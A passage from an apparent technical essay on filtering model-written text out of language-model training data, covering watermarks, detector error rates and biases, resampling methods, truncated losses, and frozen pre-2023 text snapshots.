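OpenAI's tests fit this pattern, and the company reports "substantially lower" detection for mathematics. Li Xiang, the first author of OpenAI's technical report, also says in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026) that settings tuned on English can't simply be carried over to Chinese. Editing weakens any watermark, and a complete rewrite removes it.

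The model-written text that survives a filter is therefore a biased sample. Suppose that 30 per cent of the essays and 30 per cent of the code in a corpus are model-written and watermarked, and that the detector catches 95 per cent of these essays but only 10 per cent of this code. After filtering, model-written text makes up about 2 per cent of the essays and 28 per cent of the code, a difference that an average for the whole corpus would hide.

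Probabilities are the most important output of the kind of predictor Bengio and colleagues propose, and they may be the hardest to watermark. A forecast of "70 per cent" is only a few tokens long, and a watermark that altered the number would corrupt the answer. The explanation published with the forecast could carry a watermark, but the number could not carry one when copied on its own into a table or headline.

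### Traces in the next model

If watermarked text gets past the filter, the developer may still be able to detect it after training, because a model that learns from such text picks up a little of the key's pattern. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, call this effect radioactivity. An auditor with the key checks whether the new model favours the tokens the key would have favoured in the same contexts.

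*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis, includes a study in which models were fine-tuned on instructions and answers generated by another model. A test detected the trace of the watermark with a p-value below 1 in 100,000, even when only 5 per cent of the training text was watermarked. The strength of the trace also depended on how robust the watermark was and how the fine-tuning was done. Without a watermark, tracing the source was difficult in the most realistic settings.

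A simplified calculation shows why an audit can find such a small share. If marked text is 80 per cent green and everything else is 50 per cent green, a model that reproduces a mixture containing 5 per cent marked text would produce text that is 51.5 per cent green. This excess would be too small to detect in a single web page, but about 18,000 tokens from the new model would bring the expected z-score to 4. The auditor can generate as many tokens as the test requires, but has to switch off the new model's own watermark first. Real networks won't learn the pattern equally well in every context, so a real audit may need far more text.

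In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu and colleagues (2023) deliberately trained models to imitate watermarked ones. The trained models learned to produce text with an easily detected watermark, but low-distortion watermarks took many more examples to learn, and further fine-tuning on ordinary text could remove the learned watermark. An audit should therefore come before the last stages of training, and a negative result doesn't prove that the data were clean. Neither study tested whether watermarked pages scattered through a web crawl leave a detectable trace in a large model trained from scratch.

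Gu and colleagues also point out that a model can learn another company's watermark and put it on text that company never produced. With forged watermarks, false alarms would no longer be spread evenly, because the forger could choose which material a filter deletes.

### Deployment and access to detectors

Three of the largest developers now watermark text, though OpenAI does so by default only in the EU.

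| Developer | Method | Text that carries the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini's consumer products, since 2024 |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | All 19 Claude models on its support list, worldwide |
| OpenAI | textGrain | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, in a rollout announced on 5 October 2026; elsewhere only if API customers switch it on |

Even these companies do not reliably watermark all of their models' text. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) found no sign of SynthID-Text in text from Gemini 1.5 Flash accessed through Google's API, which matched Google's account at the time. Anthropic warns that six of its older models may not reliably mark their text if a customer changes the sampling settings.

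Mistral published its own watermark on 2 December 2026. Its *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports detection rates of 91 to 95 per cent at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon* (Bergmann, 2026) notes that Meta, IBM, Microsoft and Cohere have signed the EU's code of practice. Signing commits them to marking their text but doesn't show that they already do. Open-weight models are the hardest to cover because the sampling program applies the watermarks described here, and people who run a model on their own computers can use a different program. Gu and colleagues suggest training the mark into the model, but their results show that later fine-tuning can remove it.

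A developer can check text for its own watermark without anyone's permission, and the test takes little compute because it doesn't run the model. To check for another company's watermark, it needs that company's cooperation. Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview to groups such as regulators, journalists and researchers, and to some businesses that must check their own Claude outputs. OpenAI is also starting with researchers, according to its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026). Neither arrangement is meant for a rival that wants to check billions of pages. Sharing the watermark keys would make this possible, but would also make the watermarks easier to forge. Anthropic had also published no error rates for its detector as of August 2026, according to The Next Web (2026).

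Outsiders can't easily filter by watermark without this help. Desyatirikov tested a Claude model that Anthropic says is watermarked, using a published test that looks for watermarks without the key. Ten versions of the test found nothing. A redesigned test found a shift in the model's word choices, but the result was inconclusive under the rules set in advance, and an unmarked open model later showed a shift of the same size. Even a successful test of this kind would show only that a model uses a watermark, and wouldn't identify that model's text in a crawl.

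The value of cooperation depends on what the developer wants to remove. Suppose 30 per cent of a corpus is model-written, a third of that comes from the developer's own models, and the developer's detector catches 80 per cent of it. Filtering cuts the developer's own outputs from 10 to about 2 per cent of the corpus, but the total synthetic share falls only from 30 to 24 per cent. If the developer could also check for other companies' watermarks, and three-quarters of those companies' text carried one, the same detection rate would cut the synthetic share to 12.5 per cent.

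## Filtering with detectors of model-written text

Detectors try to recognise model-written text from its wording. They need no logs, metadata or watermark keys, so a developer can use them on text from other companies' models, including the unmarked text that chatbots have produced since 2022. But their mistakes depend on how a person writes, so a detector is more likely than a watermark test to skew the human-written part of a dataset.

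### How detectors work

Some detectors need no examples of model-written text. They run a reference language model over a passage and measure how well it predicts each token. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main methods. The simplest, GLTR, shows each token's probability and rank under the reference model. Generated text contains an unusually large share of likely tokens, but so do contracts, recipes and famous quotations.

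DetectGPT compares a passage with slightly altered versions of itself. Almost any alteration makes a generated passage less probable, because the generator already chose likely wording, whereas altering a person's sentence often makes it more probable. Fast-DetectGPT gets a similar measure much faster by comparing each token with alternatives the reference model could have produced at the same point.

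Binoculars uses two closely related models. It divides the passage's average log loss under one model by the average log loss that model would assign to the other model's predictions. An unusual subject raises both losses, so the ratio stays informative. If the predictions would have an average loss of 3.0, a passage with a loss of 2.5 has a ratio of 0.83 and looks generated, while one with a loss of 3.3 has a ratio of 1.1 and looks human.

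Trained classifiers learn to distinguish model-written from human-written text using labelled examples. Open Pangram, the main detector that Visokay and colleagues used on web pages, is a 3-billion-parameter language model retrained for this task. A classifier can use many more features of the text than a detector based on a single ratio, but it may do worse on subjects and generators missing from its training examples.

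Developers can now also ask a general-purpose model who wrote a text. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97 per cent of the fully model-written documents, the same share as the commercial classifier Pangram 4.1. One of the authors works for the company that makes Pangram.

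### Error rates on different kinds of text

The share of human text that a detector wrongly flags varies enormously with the test:

| Detector | Human-written text | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4.1 | 9,687 English documents from public datasets | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | The same documents | 0.01% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 812 recent news articles that Pangram classed as human | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Human documents in a smaller sample of the same datasets | 14.4% |
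| Open Pangram | English-only web pages from before 2022 | 4.5% |
| Open Pangram | Pages from before 2022 that mix English with another language | 28.5% |

The first three rows come from Desai and colleagues' most careful tests. Before counting false positives, they removed all non-English text and old web snippets that contained machine-translated spam or model-written summaries. Web crawls contain plenty of such material, so Visokay and colleagues' rates are a better guide to how much a filter would delete from a crawl. Some of the 812 news articles may be true detections, since nobody verified who wrote them.

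A small test with no errors is weak evidence of a detector's accuracy. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero both correctly classified all 200 human texts in a sample from the public benchmark RAID. A detector that misclassifies 1.5 per cent of human texts would still have about a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score on a sample of that size.

The threshold also affects how often a detector flags human-written text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both detectors on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT's release. Both rarely labeled these essays "AI", but GPTZero's error rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted the label "mixed" and accepted less confident verdicts. Someone cleaning a corpus may be tempted to use these looser settings because they catch more model-written text.

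Visokay and colleagues found that open Pangram wrongly flagged human-written text less often than Binoculars on .gov and .edu sites but more often on .com sites. Binoculars caught only 15 per cent of the model-written text in the non-English part of their multilingual benchmark. A filter built on Binoculars would therefore clean the English part of a corpus but leave in most of the model-written text in other languages.

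Non-native writers are a particular concern because people with a smaller vocabulary tend to write more predictable sentences, and many detectors use predictability as a sign of model-written text. Liang and colleagues reported in 2023 that seven detectors then in use wrongly flagged, on average, more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers. Detectors have improved greatly since, but low average error rates don't show that the gap between native and non-native writers has closed. Myakala and colleagues did not test writing by non-native speakers, but they warn that false positives would fall on groups who already have little text in training corpora.

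Dates can mislead a detector too. Desai and colleagues changed every year to "2026" in 190 dated documents. For three leading models, this changed no more verdicts than rerunning the same prompt. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed 30 of its 190 verdicts on whether a person or a model had supplied the ideas, nearly all of them towards a model. A filter with this weakness would remove recent human writing more often than older human writing, making the corpus less current.

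Most detectors don't distinguish text written by a developer's own models from text written by other models. Desai and colleagues gave models stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 11 companies' models and asked which company's model had written each one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was right for 98 per cent of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. No model they tested was right for more than 35 per cent of the texts from the other eight companies. The models usually mistook text from Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude's. Anthropic could use this method to remove most of Claude's writing, but it would also remove much of Kimi K3's.

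Some models can recognise a model's ideas in a person's own words. One of the datasets contains stories that people wrote from a model's ideas. In a sample of these, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas in 98 per cent of the stories, and Gemini 4 Argon did so in 30 per cent. Detectors like these could therefore catch some of the downstream influence that logs and watermarks miss. But an opinion that a chatbot suggested months earlier may be harder to detect, because it is a much weaker form of influence than a plot taken from a model.

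### How a filter changes the training target

As with watermarks, a filter with the selection function a(x) changes document x's share of the human-written text from p(x) to

p(x)a(x) / Z, where Z = Σ p(x)a(x)

Z is the overall share of human text that the filter keeps. Since log loss is strictly proper, this altered distribution becomes the training target, and more data filtered the same way only brings the model closer to it.

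Suppose a corpus has one million documents, 30 per cent of them model-written. A detector catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the human documents. Removing every flagged document leaves 30,000 model-written documents and 665,000 human ones, so the synthetic share λ falls from 30 to 4.3 per cent. The filter also discards 35,000 human documents, a loss that would hardly matter if they were a random sample of the human text.

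Suppose that one genre makes up 10 per cent of human text, and that the detector wrongly flags 30 per cent of it but only 2 per cent of everything else. For every 100 human documents, filtering leaves 7 from this genre and 88.2 from the others, so the genre's share falls to 7.4 per cent. If the developer screens the remaining text again for each new release, and each detector errs independently at the same rates, the share falls to 5.4 per cent after two rounds and 3.9 per cent after three.

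A predictor answers questions using conditional probabilities, which a filter can leave unchanged even when it removes many documents. If a filter removes a third of all contracts, and removes every kind equally often, contracts become rarer but what usually follows the words "governing law" stays the same. The answers change when the filter removes documents that reach some conclusions more often than documents that reach others.

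For example, 60 per cent of human documents on a disputed question might answer yes, in formal prose that the detector flags 30 per cent of the time. The other 40 per cent answer no, in casual prose that it flags 2 per cent of the time. Removing the flagged documents lowers the share answering yes among human documents from 60 to 52 per cent. A posterior computed as if the remaining documents were a fair sample of opinion will then be wrong about how people disagree.

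A developer who knows a(x) can undo much of this by counting each surviving document 1/a(x) times. In the genre example, a document from the heavily flagged genre would count 1.43 times and any other document 1.02 times, which restores the 10 per cent share. The correction requires error rates measured on text known to be written by people. It also gives extra weight to any model-written text that the filter missed in the heavily flagged genre, and it can't restore a kind of writing that the filter removes completely.

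In *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, Han, Liang and colleagues (2025) instead choose the selection function by its effect on the trained model. They fit a simple statistical model to a small set of items labelled as good. They then train a filter to select data that bring the next model's parameters closer to that fit, while also matching the labels. This counteracts the random walk that would otherwise carry the parameters away from their true values. According to the abstract, the method converges with samples of constant size, but the theorem assumes that random error shrinks to zero, which requires samples that grow at least slowly. The filter also pulls the model towards the labelled set, including any errors in it.

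### Resampling instead of deleting

A detector that gives probabilities offers an alternative to keeping or deleting each document. Let m(x) be the probability that document x is model-written, and let g(x) be its share of the unfiltered pool. If the probabilities are correct for this pool, Bayes' rule gives

g(x) × (1 − m(x)) = (1 − λ) × p(x)

Sampling each document with a weight of 1 − m(x) therefore reproduces the human distribution exactly. For example, a pool might contain 100 similar documents, 40 written by people and 60 by models. If the detector can't tell them apart, it gives each a 60 per cent chance of being model-written. A filter that deletes everything above 50 per cent would remove all 100. With a weight of 0.4 each, they count as 40 documents, which matches the number written by people. However, 60 per cent of what the next model learns from these documents still comes from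 models, including any false claims that don't affect the detector's score.

In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) tested a version of this idea on GPT-2 and SmolLM2, two families of small language models. They split Wikipedia articles into passages of 512 tokens and had each model write the second half of every passage. The next generation started from the original pretrained model and trained on these continuations, mixed with human text. They repeated this process for ten generations.

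Drayson and colleagues' detector was a classifier with 150 million parameters, trained on text from ten subject areas and 27 language models. It classified 95 per cent of similar test documents correctly. Accuracy fell to 86 per cent on text from four subject areas and a language model, GPT-4, that were absent from its training data. To make its probabilities less overconfident, Drayson and colleagues softened the training labels and divided its raw scores by a constant fitted to data. They then sampled a new training set from the pool, favouring documents with a higher predicted probability of being human-written. They allowed repeats, and the new set was 1.5 times as large as the pool.

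This table shows the final model's perplexity compared with training on the whole pool, when human and generated text were equally common:

| Model | How it chose each token | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | From its full distribution | −25.7% |
| GPT-2 | From the 50 most likely tokens | −4.5% |
| SmolLM2, 360 million parameters | At a temperature of 0.9 | −2.2% |
| SmolLM2, 360 million parameters | From the 50 most likely tokens | −3.1% |
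| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | From the 50 most likely tokens | −4.2% |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion parameters | From the 50 most likely tokens | −0.9% |

These figures come from a preprint. The final version, presented at the EMNLP conference in November 2025, covers four models with 124 million to 1.7 billion parameters. In both versions, Drayson and colleagues report that resampling prevented collapse and did better than training on human text alone, which is what a perfect detector would make possible. Resampling's advantage over training on the unfiltered pool was smallest for the largest model.

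The detector tended to overestimate the chance that a text was model-written, so its best cut-off was 0.867 instead of 0.5. To compensate, they changed the formula above by raising 1 − m(x) to the power 1/(1 − 0.867), about 7.5. This magnifies small differences between human documents. A document with m = 0.2 is about 35,000 times as likely to enter the new training set as one with m = 0.8, even though both are on the human side of the cut-off. If the detector gives one genre of human writing slightly higher scores, these weights could almost remove that genre.

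### Why a better test score doesn't show a preserved target

A method can beat human-only training even if it shifts the target away from the human distribution. A model trained on limited data also has random error, and reducing that error can improve results by more than the shift harms them.

Suppose the true rate of an event is 0.7. An estimate from 100 human records is right on average but typically off by 0.046. A method that adds generated data might settle around 0.69, with a random error of 0.02, so it is typically off by only 0.022 and would score better on most tests. With unlimited human data, though, the human-only estimate would reach 0.7, while a method whose target had moved to 0.69 would still be off by 0.01.

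The amount of training may also explain part of Drayson and colleagues' result. Each run made one pass through its data, and the resampled set was 1.5 times the size of the pool. When the pool is an equal mixture of human and model text, a perfect filter leaves only half of it. Unless the researchers adjusted for this, the resampled model trained on three times as many examples as the human-only one.

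The test set contained only Wikipedia articles that editors had rated good or better, so it couldn't reveal much distortion between genres. A model could get better at predicting these articles while getting worse at predicting people's letters or forum posts.

Resampling with repeats is also a problem for a posterior-matching target, because a repeated document isn't new evidence. In the earlier coin example, ten real flips gave the belief Beta(8, 4), with a standard deviation of 0.131. Drawing 15 flips with repeats from those ten would typically give about Beta(11.5, 5.5), with a standard deviation of 0.110. The belief narrows even though there are no new flips. A developer can avoid this by giving the documents weights that add up to no more than the number of independent human records.

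### Screening whole collections

Judging a collection of documents together is easier than judging each one, because random errors partly cancel out. SynthSentry, built by Myakala and colleagues, measures how varied a corpus's vocabulary is, how quickly its word sequences become rare, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each text is. Generated text tends to have a narrower vocabulary and fewer rare sequences, and the models tend to disagree less about it.

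The system compares these statistics, f, with their average μ in text from before language models were common. The score is

s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

where Σ records how much the statistics normally vary and how far they vary together. With a single statistic, s would be the number of standard deviations from the average. Using all three together prevents two related statistics from counting the same oddity twice.

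In a small test that used hand-written templates in place of model output, the score had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the true share of artificial text. Vocabulary alone did slightly better, at 0.97, probably because the templates were so repetitive. Fluent chatbot prose would be a harder test.

The false-positive rate depended heavily on calibration. Myakala and colleagues aimed to flag 5 per cent of clean text. When they set the threshold from the same 15 documents they used to fit the score, they flagged 21 per cent of the legal, clinical and encyclopedic samples and none of the news. When they set it from a separate pool of 100 clean documents per genre, they flagged between 4 and 7 per cent in every genre. Calibrating by genre would largely remove the bias in the earlier example, but most of these samples came from templates, and real contracts vary more.

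They also tested pruning, which removes the most suspicious batches first. The corpus had 37 batches, about 70 per cent of them artificial, and contained eight invented facts. They trained a small model on the remaining batches and tested whether it recalled those facts. It recalled seven or eight whether they had removed nothing or 60 per cent of the batches. When they removed 75 per cent, it recalled six facts if the artificial text came from templates and five if it came from a small language model, because pruning had deleted the documents that stated the others.

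The artificial text had caused no measurable harm in this test, so there was no damage for pruning to repair. The loss at 75 per cent follows from arithmetic. If a developer removes a fraction f of a corpus, and f is greater than the artificial share λ, they lose at least (f − λ)/(1 − λ) of the human text, even if the detector ranks every document perfectly. Removing 40 per cent of a corpus with λ = 0.3 deletes at least a seventh of its human text. Developers seldom know λ, so they can't be sure when to stop removing text.

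### A loss that ignores confident predictions

Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, build a kind of detector into the training loss. They observed that a model gives higher probabilities to tokens in its own text than to tokens in new text. Their truncated cross-entropy therefore ignores any token that the model already predicts with high confidence. If q is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, the loss is

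−log q if q ≤ γ, and 0 if q > γ

with γ = 0.9 in their main experiments. This needs no labels and costs almost nothing, but the loss is no longer strictly proper, or even proper. The table shows the average penalty for a yes-or-no event:

| True probability | Penalty for announcing it honestly | Penalty for announcing just over 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 95% | 0.15 | 0.12 |
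| 99% | 0.05 | 0.02 |

When the true probability is above about 76 per cent, the forecaster does best by announcing a number above 90 per cent but as close to it as possible. There is no exact minimum, because the full penalty applies again at 90 per cent itself.

Ordinary training adjusts a model in small steps, so its estimate usually wouldn't jump from 80 to just over 90 per cent. The model would more likely learn probabilities up to 90 per cent correctly and then stop. Above that level, examples in which the event happens have no effect on training, and the few in which it doesn't happen push the estimate back down. This is a poor property for a predictor meant to estimate risks. If an accident has a 1 per cent chance, the model's estimate that it won't happen would stay near 90 per cent, so it would put the risk at about 10 per cent.

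The method delayed collapse in experiments by Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues, who trained two models with about a billion parameters each, one from Meta's Llama family and one from Google's Gemma family. At each of six stages, they replaced the earlier training text with newly generated versions and added some fresh human text. In one test, the Llama model lasted 2.3 times as long before its knowledge of the original text fell below a set level, although the paper's conclusion gives the figure as 1.7. After the last stage on a mixed dataset, its average benchmark score was 55.5 per cent, compared with 52.9 per cent for normal training.

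Most of these benchmarks check only which continuation gets the higher probability, so they wouldn't reveal a cap at 90 per cent. The word frequencies in the model's outputs also stayed closer to those of the original articles, which is better evidence that some of the human distribution survived. They explain this using a simple bell curve. Biased sampling narrows the curve in each generation, while ignoring the most likely values widens it. In their simulation, a threshold of 0.85 made the two effects roughly balance, but 0.80 could make the spread grow without limit. Because the loss offsets one distortion with another, it has to be retuned whenever the sampling changes.

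### Whether better models must be harder to detect

There is a mathematical limit on every detector. Let D be the largest difference between the probabilities that human writers and a model give to any set of documents. The documents that a detector flags are one such set, so

catch rate − false-positive rate ≤ D

If D is 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of human documents can catch at most 21 per cent of model-written ones. If a model reproduced human writing perfectly, D would be zero and no detector could do better than chance. Since language models learn by imitating human text, this suggests that detection should become harder.

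However, D usually grows with the amount of text. Suppose a phrase appears in 10 per cent of human sentences and 12 per cent of a model's. One sentence gives almost no evidence of its origin. In 2,000 independent sentences, a person would use the phrase about 200 times and the model about 240 times, a difference of three standard deviations. As long as any difference remains, enough text from one source will reveal it. This may help to filter a website or user account that publishes a lot, but not a single short post.

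So far, detection has become more accurate as models have improved. Desai and colleagues counted how often models identified both who supplied the ideas and who wrote the prose in a sample of 860 documents. GPT-4o (2024) identified both for 27 per cent of documents, GPT-5.2 (2025) for 59 per cent, and Claude Fable 5.2 for 91 per cent. The result for Gemini 4 Carbon implies that D was at least about 0.97 for the fully human and fully model-written documents in the study's datasets. Developers train chatbots to be helpful and consistent as well as to imitate people, which probably makes chatbots' style easier to recognise. The trend towards more accurate detection could reverse if a company trained its model to write less recognisably, or if people started to write more like chatbots.

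Undetectable text would harm some targets less than others. Mixing a share λ of model-written text into human text shifts the distribution by at most λ × D. With λ = 0.3 and D = 0.2, the share of any set of documents changes by at most 6 percentage points. If D is zero, the distribution doesn't change. But updating a posterior on the text as evidence can still make it overconfident, as with the 90 generated coin flips.

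### The cost of detection at web scale

Desai and colleagues calculate that checking 1,000 documents costs $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram 4.1 at its standard price. Checking the 443 million documents that FineWeb took from two crawls would cost about $12 million with GPT-6.1 Sol or $167 million with Pangram, assuming documents of similar length and no discount.

A developer can run a smaller detector on its own computers. As a rule of thumb, reading a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. Compared with training a 70-billion-parameter model once on the same text, the costs are:

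| Detector | Cost as a share of training |
|---|---|
| Drayson and colleagues' classifier, 150 million parameters | 0.07% |
| Open Pangram, 3 billion parameters | 1.4% |
| Binoculars with two 7-billion-parameter models | 6.7% |

Myakala and colleagues ran SynthSentry's three small models on an ordinary processor, one document at a time, which took 3,700 to 7,000 processor-hours per billion tokens. At that rate, a trillion tokens would take one processor core 400 to 800 years. Graphics processors would be much faster. The vocabulary and word-sequence statistics took less than three hours per billion tokens, so the researchers suggest calculating these first and running the models only on borderline batches. In their test, this cut the computing time by 62 per cent.

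The cheapest detectors are also more likely to make mistakes skewed toward certain kinds of text, as suggested by Drayson and colleagues' classifier, which was less accurate on new subjects. A developer could filter the whole corpus with a small classifier and use an expensive model to check a random sample of what it kept and deleted. At GPT-6.1 Sol's price, checking 100,000 documents would cost about $2,700 and would show which genres the filter deletes too often.

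## Frozen snapshots from before 2023

A snapshot is a corpus fixed at a known date and never extended. If that date is before a model's first release, nothing in the snapshot can be a consequence of that model's answers. This rules out the model's own outputs, and also any forum posts, price rises and changed opinions that resulted from them. Output logs, watermarks and detectors mostly miss these indirect effects because they depend on some trace that the model leaves in a text.

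### What a cut-off date guarantees

The guarantee for a single training run does not cover record n + 1, which earlier answers can influence. A frozen snapshot has no record n + 1, so every run trains towards the same posterior Pₙ, whatever answers earlier versions gave.

As a filter, a frozen snapshot has a selection function a(x) that is 1 for text from before the cut-off and 0 for everything later. If the dates are right, it excludes all of the model's own outputs and keeps all the older human text, but it also excludes all human text written since the cut-off.

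The right cutoff date depends on whose outputs the developer wants to exclude. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and began offering GPT-3 to customers in 2020, so text from 2022 may already contain its models' outputs. A laboratory that released its first model in 2026 could use text up to 2025 without including its own model's outputs, though the text would include plenty from other companies' models. The end of 2022 is a reasonable compromise, since ChatGPT came out on 30 November of that year and model-written text was still rare.

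Developers can lose some of this protection if they later filter a frozen snapshot with a newer model. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) built a dated web corpus without a standard quality filter because the filter had been trained on pages from all periods. If a developer has a 2026 chatbot score pages from 2021 and keeps the best ones, the text is still from 2021, but the newer model has determined the mixture.

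### The archives

Physicists have had a similar problem with steel. Fallout from nuclear tests contaminated steel made after 1945, so builders of very sensitive radiation detectors looked for older metal, known as low-background steel, such as plates from salvaged ships. In 2023, John Graham-Cumming, a former chief technology officer of Cloudflare, borrowed the name for a website that lists collections of text, images and code from before AI-generated content became common.

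The comparison with pre-nuclear steel has limits. According to Electronic Design's *Why Pre-Nuclear Steel Matters for Ultra-Sensitive Radiation Detectors*, custom-made stainless steel and titanium can now replace the salvaged metal. Fallout has also declined since countries stopped testing nuclear bombs in the open air, while the share of web pages with model-written text is still rising.

| Archive | Latest material | Contents |
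|---|---|---|
| Arctic Code Vault | February 2020 | Public code from GitHub, stored on film in a disused coal mine on Svalbard |
| wordfreq | 2021 | Word frequencies in over 40 languages |
| Wikipedia dump | August 2022 | The text of the encyclopedia |
| DCLM-Pool | December 2022 | Text from all Common Crawl releases up to that month |
| Institutional Books | Mostly 19th and 20th centuries | 242 billion tokens from Harvard Library's scanned books |

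The last crawl in DCLM-Pool ran into December 2022, so a strict cut-off at ChatGPT's release would exclude that crawl. Developers who missed the August 2022 Wikipedia dump can roughly rebuild it from a later one that includes the edit history, because every revision has a timestamp. Pages that editors have since deleted will be missing.

Robyn Speer, who built wordfreq, announced in 2024 that it would receive no more updates. One reason was that generated text had made newer word counts unreliable as a record of how people write. In *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, Speer also objects to tools for collecting text now mostly serving generative AI, and says people are right to be defensive about them. wordfreq's word counts contain too little information to train a predictor, but they can help calibrate tests.

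Website owners have acted on that defensiveness, and in July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. Old crawls still contain pages from sites that now block crawlers. A new crawl contains too much from sites whose owners welcome crawlers or haven't thought about them, which distorts the human part of the corpus in the same way as a biased detector.

Scanning printed books can enlarge a stock of old text without moving the cut-off date, because a book from 1985 is free of chatbot influence even if it is scanned in 2026. According to a US court ruling in June 2025, Anthropic bought millions of printed books, many second-hand, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Harvard's 242 billion tokens came from nearly a million volumes, so a trillion tokens would take about four million.

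A model's outputs could still influence the choice of books, because that choice happens now. If a chatbot drew up the shopping list, the new snapshot would over-represent whatever it recommended. Buying a library's entire surplus stock would avoid this.

### Proving the date

A date on a page is weak evidence of when the text was written, since anyone can type one. Hashes, the short codes developers use to match texts, give much stronger proof. Suppose an archivist computed the hash of a corpus in 2022 and published it that year somewhere nobody could alter later, such as a printed newspaper. Anyone can recompute the hash today, and a match shows that the whole corpus existed when the hash was published.

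One hash can cover any number of documents. The archivist hashes each document, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating until one hash is left. A billion documents take 30 rounds. To prove that a document belongs to the corpus, its owner needs to supply only the document and 30 hashes. The method can't show that a text was first written in 2022, but a snapshot only requires that the text existed by the end of that year.

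Where nobody published a hash, developers have to trust the archive's records, such as Common Crawl's fetch times. Separate institutions hold copies of the same releases, so a forger would have to change all of them.

Dates in book catalogues are less dependable. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English text dated 1700 to 1913. It still gave answers about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both to journals and other serials that the catalogue lists under the year they began. A volume from the 1960s had passed the filter because its series began before 1913.

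*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes other leaks. Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, was trained on text dated before 1931, yet it can give some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Old books may contain modern introductions and footnotes, and some modern documents are misdated.

They also found that the newest image-reading models, which transcribe scanned pages more accurately than older software, tend to insert modern facts. This matters for anyone trying to exclude model-written text, because when a language model transcribes an 1890 page in 2026, every word in the file is the model's output, even if nearly all of them match the page.

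### Machine-made text from before 2023

In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) ran a detector on two web corpora year by year. The estimated probability of AI-generated text was flat until ChatGPT's release and then rose sharply. The earlier estimates could reflect mostly false alarms, so the flat trend shows that generated text wasn't spreading noticeably, but not that there was none.

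Snapshots from 2022 contain some GPT-2 and GPT-3 text, template-generated spam, and a great deal of machine translation, especially in smaller languages. Filters can remove some of this text. The rest does limited harm because a frozen snapshot never takes in the outputs of models trained on it. If models had written 1 per cent of the corpus, the share of any group of documents would be off by at most 1 percentage point, and later releases would not add to the error.

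### How much human text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for the value of repeated training. The researchers' group, Epoch AI, gives a 90 per cent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues expected models to use the whole stock at some point between 2026 and 2032. For comparison, Alibaba trained its open-weight Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025, nearly twice Trinity Large's 20 trillion.

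Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, told Semafor in 2024 that data on the internet was growing by about 7 per cent a year. At that rate, a snapshot from the end of 2022 would hold 76 per cent of the data available four years later, and about half of that available after ten years. It would miss a smaller share of the human text, because language models wrote part of the new material.

Developers can download much less than 300 trillion tokens of text. Li and colleagues' corpus has 29 trillion tokens of English from crawls between May 2013 and July 2024, after basic filtering. No month supplied more than 500 billion, so at least 19 trillion must date from before 2023. These totals include many pages repeated across crawls, because Li and colleagues removed duplicates only within each month.

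Other languages have far less text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) assembled 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918. An earlier, carefully annotated collection for 1830 to 1918 had about a million words, enough by a common rule of thumb to train a model of only 100,000 parameters.

### Training on the same text several times

A developer with too little old text can train on it more than once. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises the standard result from 2023. Up to about four passes are nearly as good as fresh text. Further passes still help noticeably until about the sixteenth, and the gains end at around 40.

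Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly. Let U be the number of unique tokens and D the total including repeats. They found the amount of fresh text, F, that would give the same loss in a single pass. The average value of a repeated token is then

η = (F − U) / (D − U)

which is 1 if repeats are as good as fresh text and 0 if they are useless. In models of 23 to 361 million parameters, the second pass had a value between 0.87 and 1.02. The average value fell to one half after four or five passes in runs with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in runs with 300.

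Suppose a developer has 5 trillion tokens of good pre-2023 text and trains a 70-billion-parameter model on it four times. That makes 20 trillion tokens, or 286 per parameter. At about that ratio, Chai and Xiong's values were roughly 0.9 for two passes and 0.65 for eight, so four passes should be worth between 15 and 18.5 trillion fresh tokens. This estimate is rough because the model is nearly 200 times larger than any in their main experiment.

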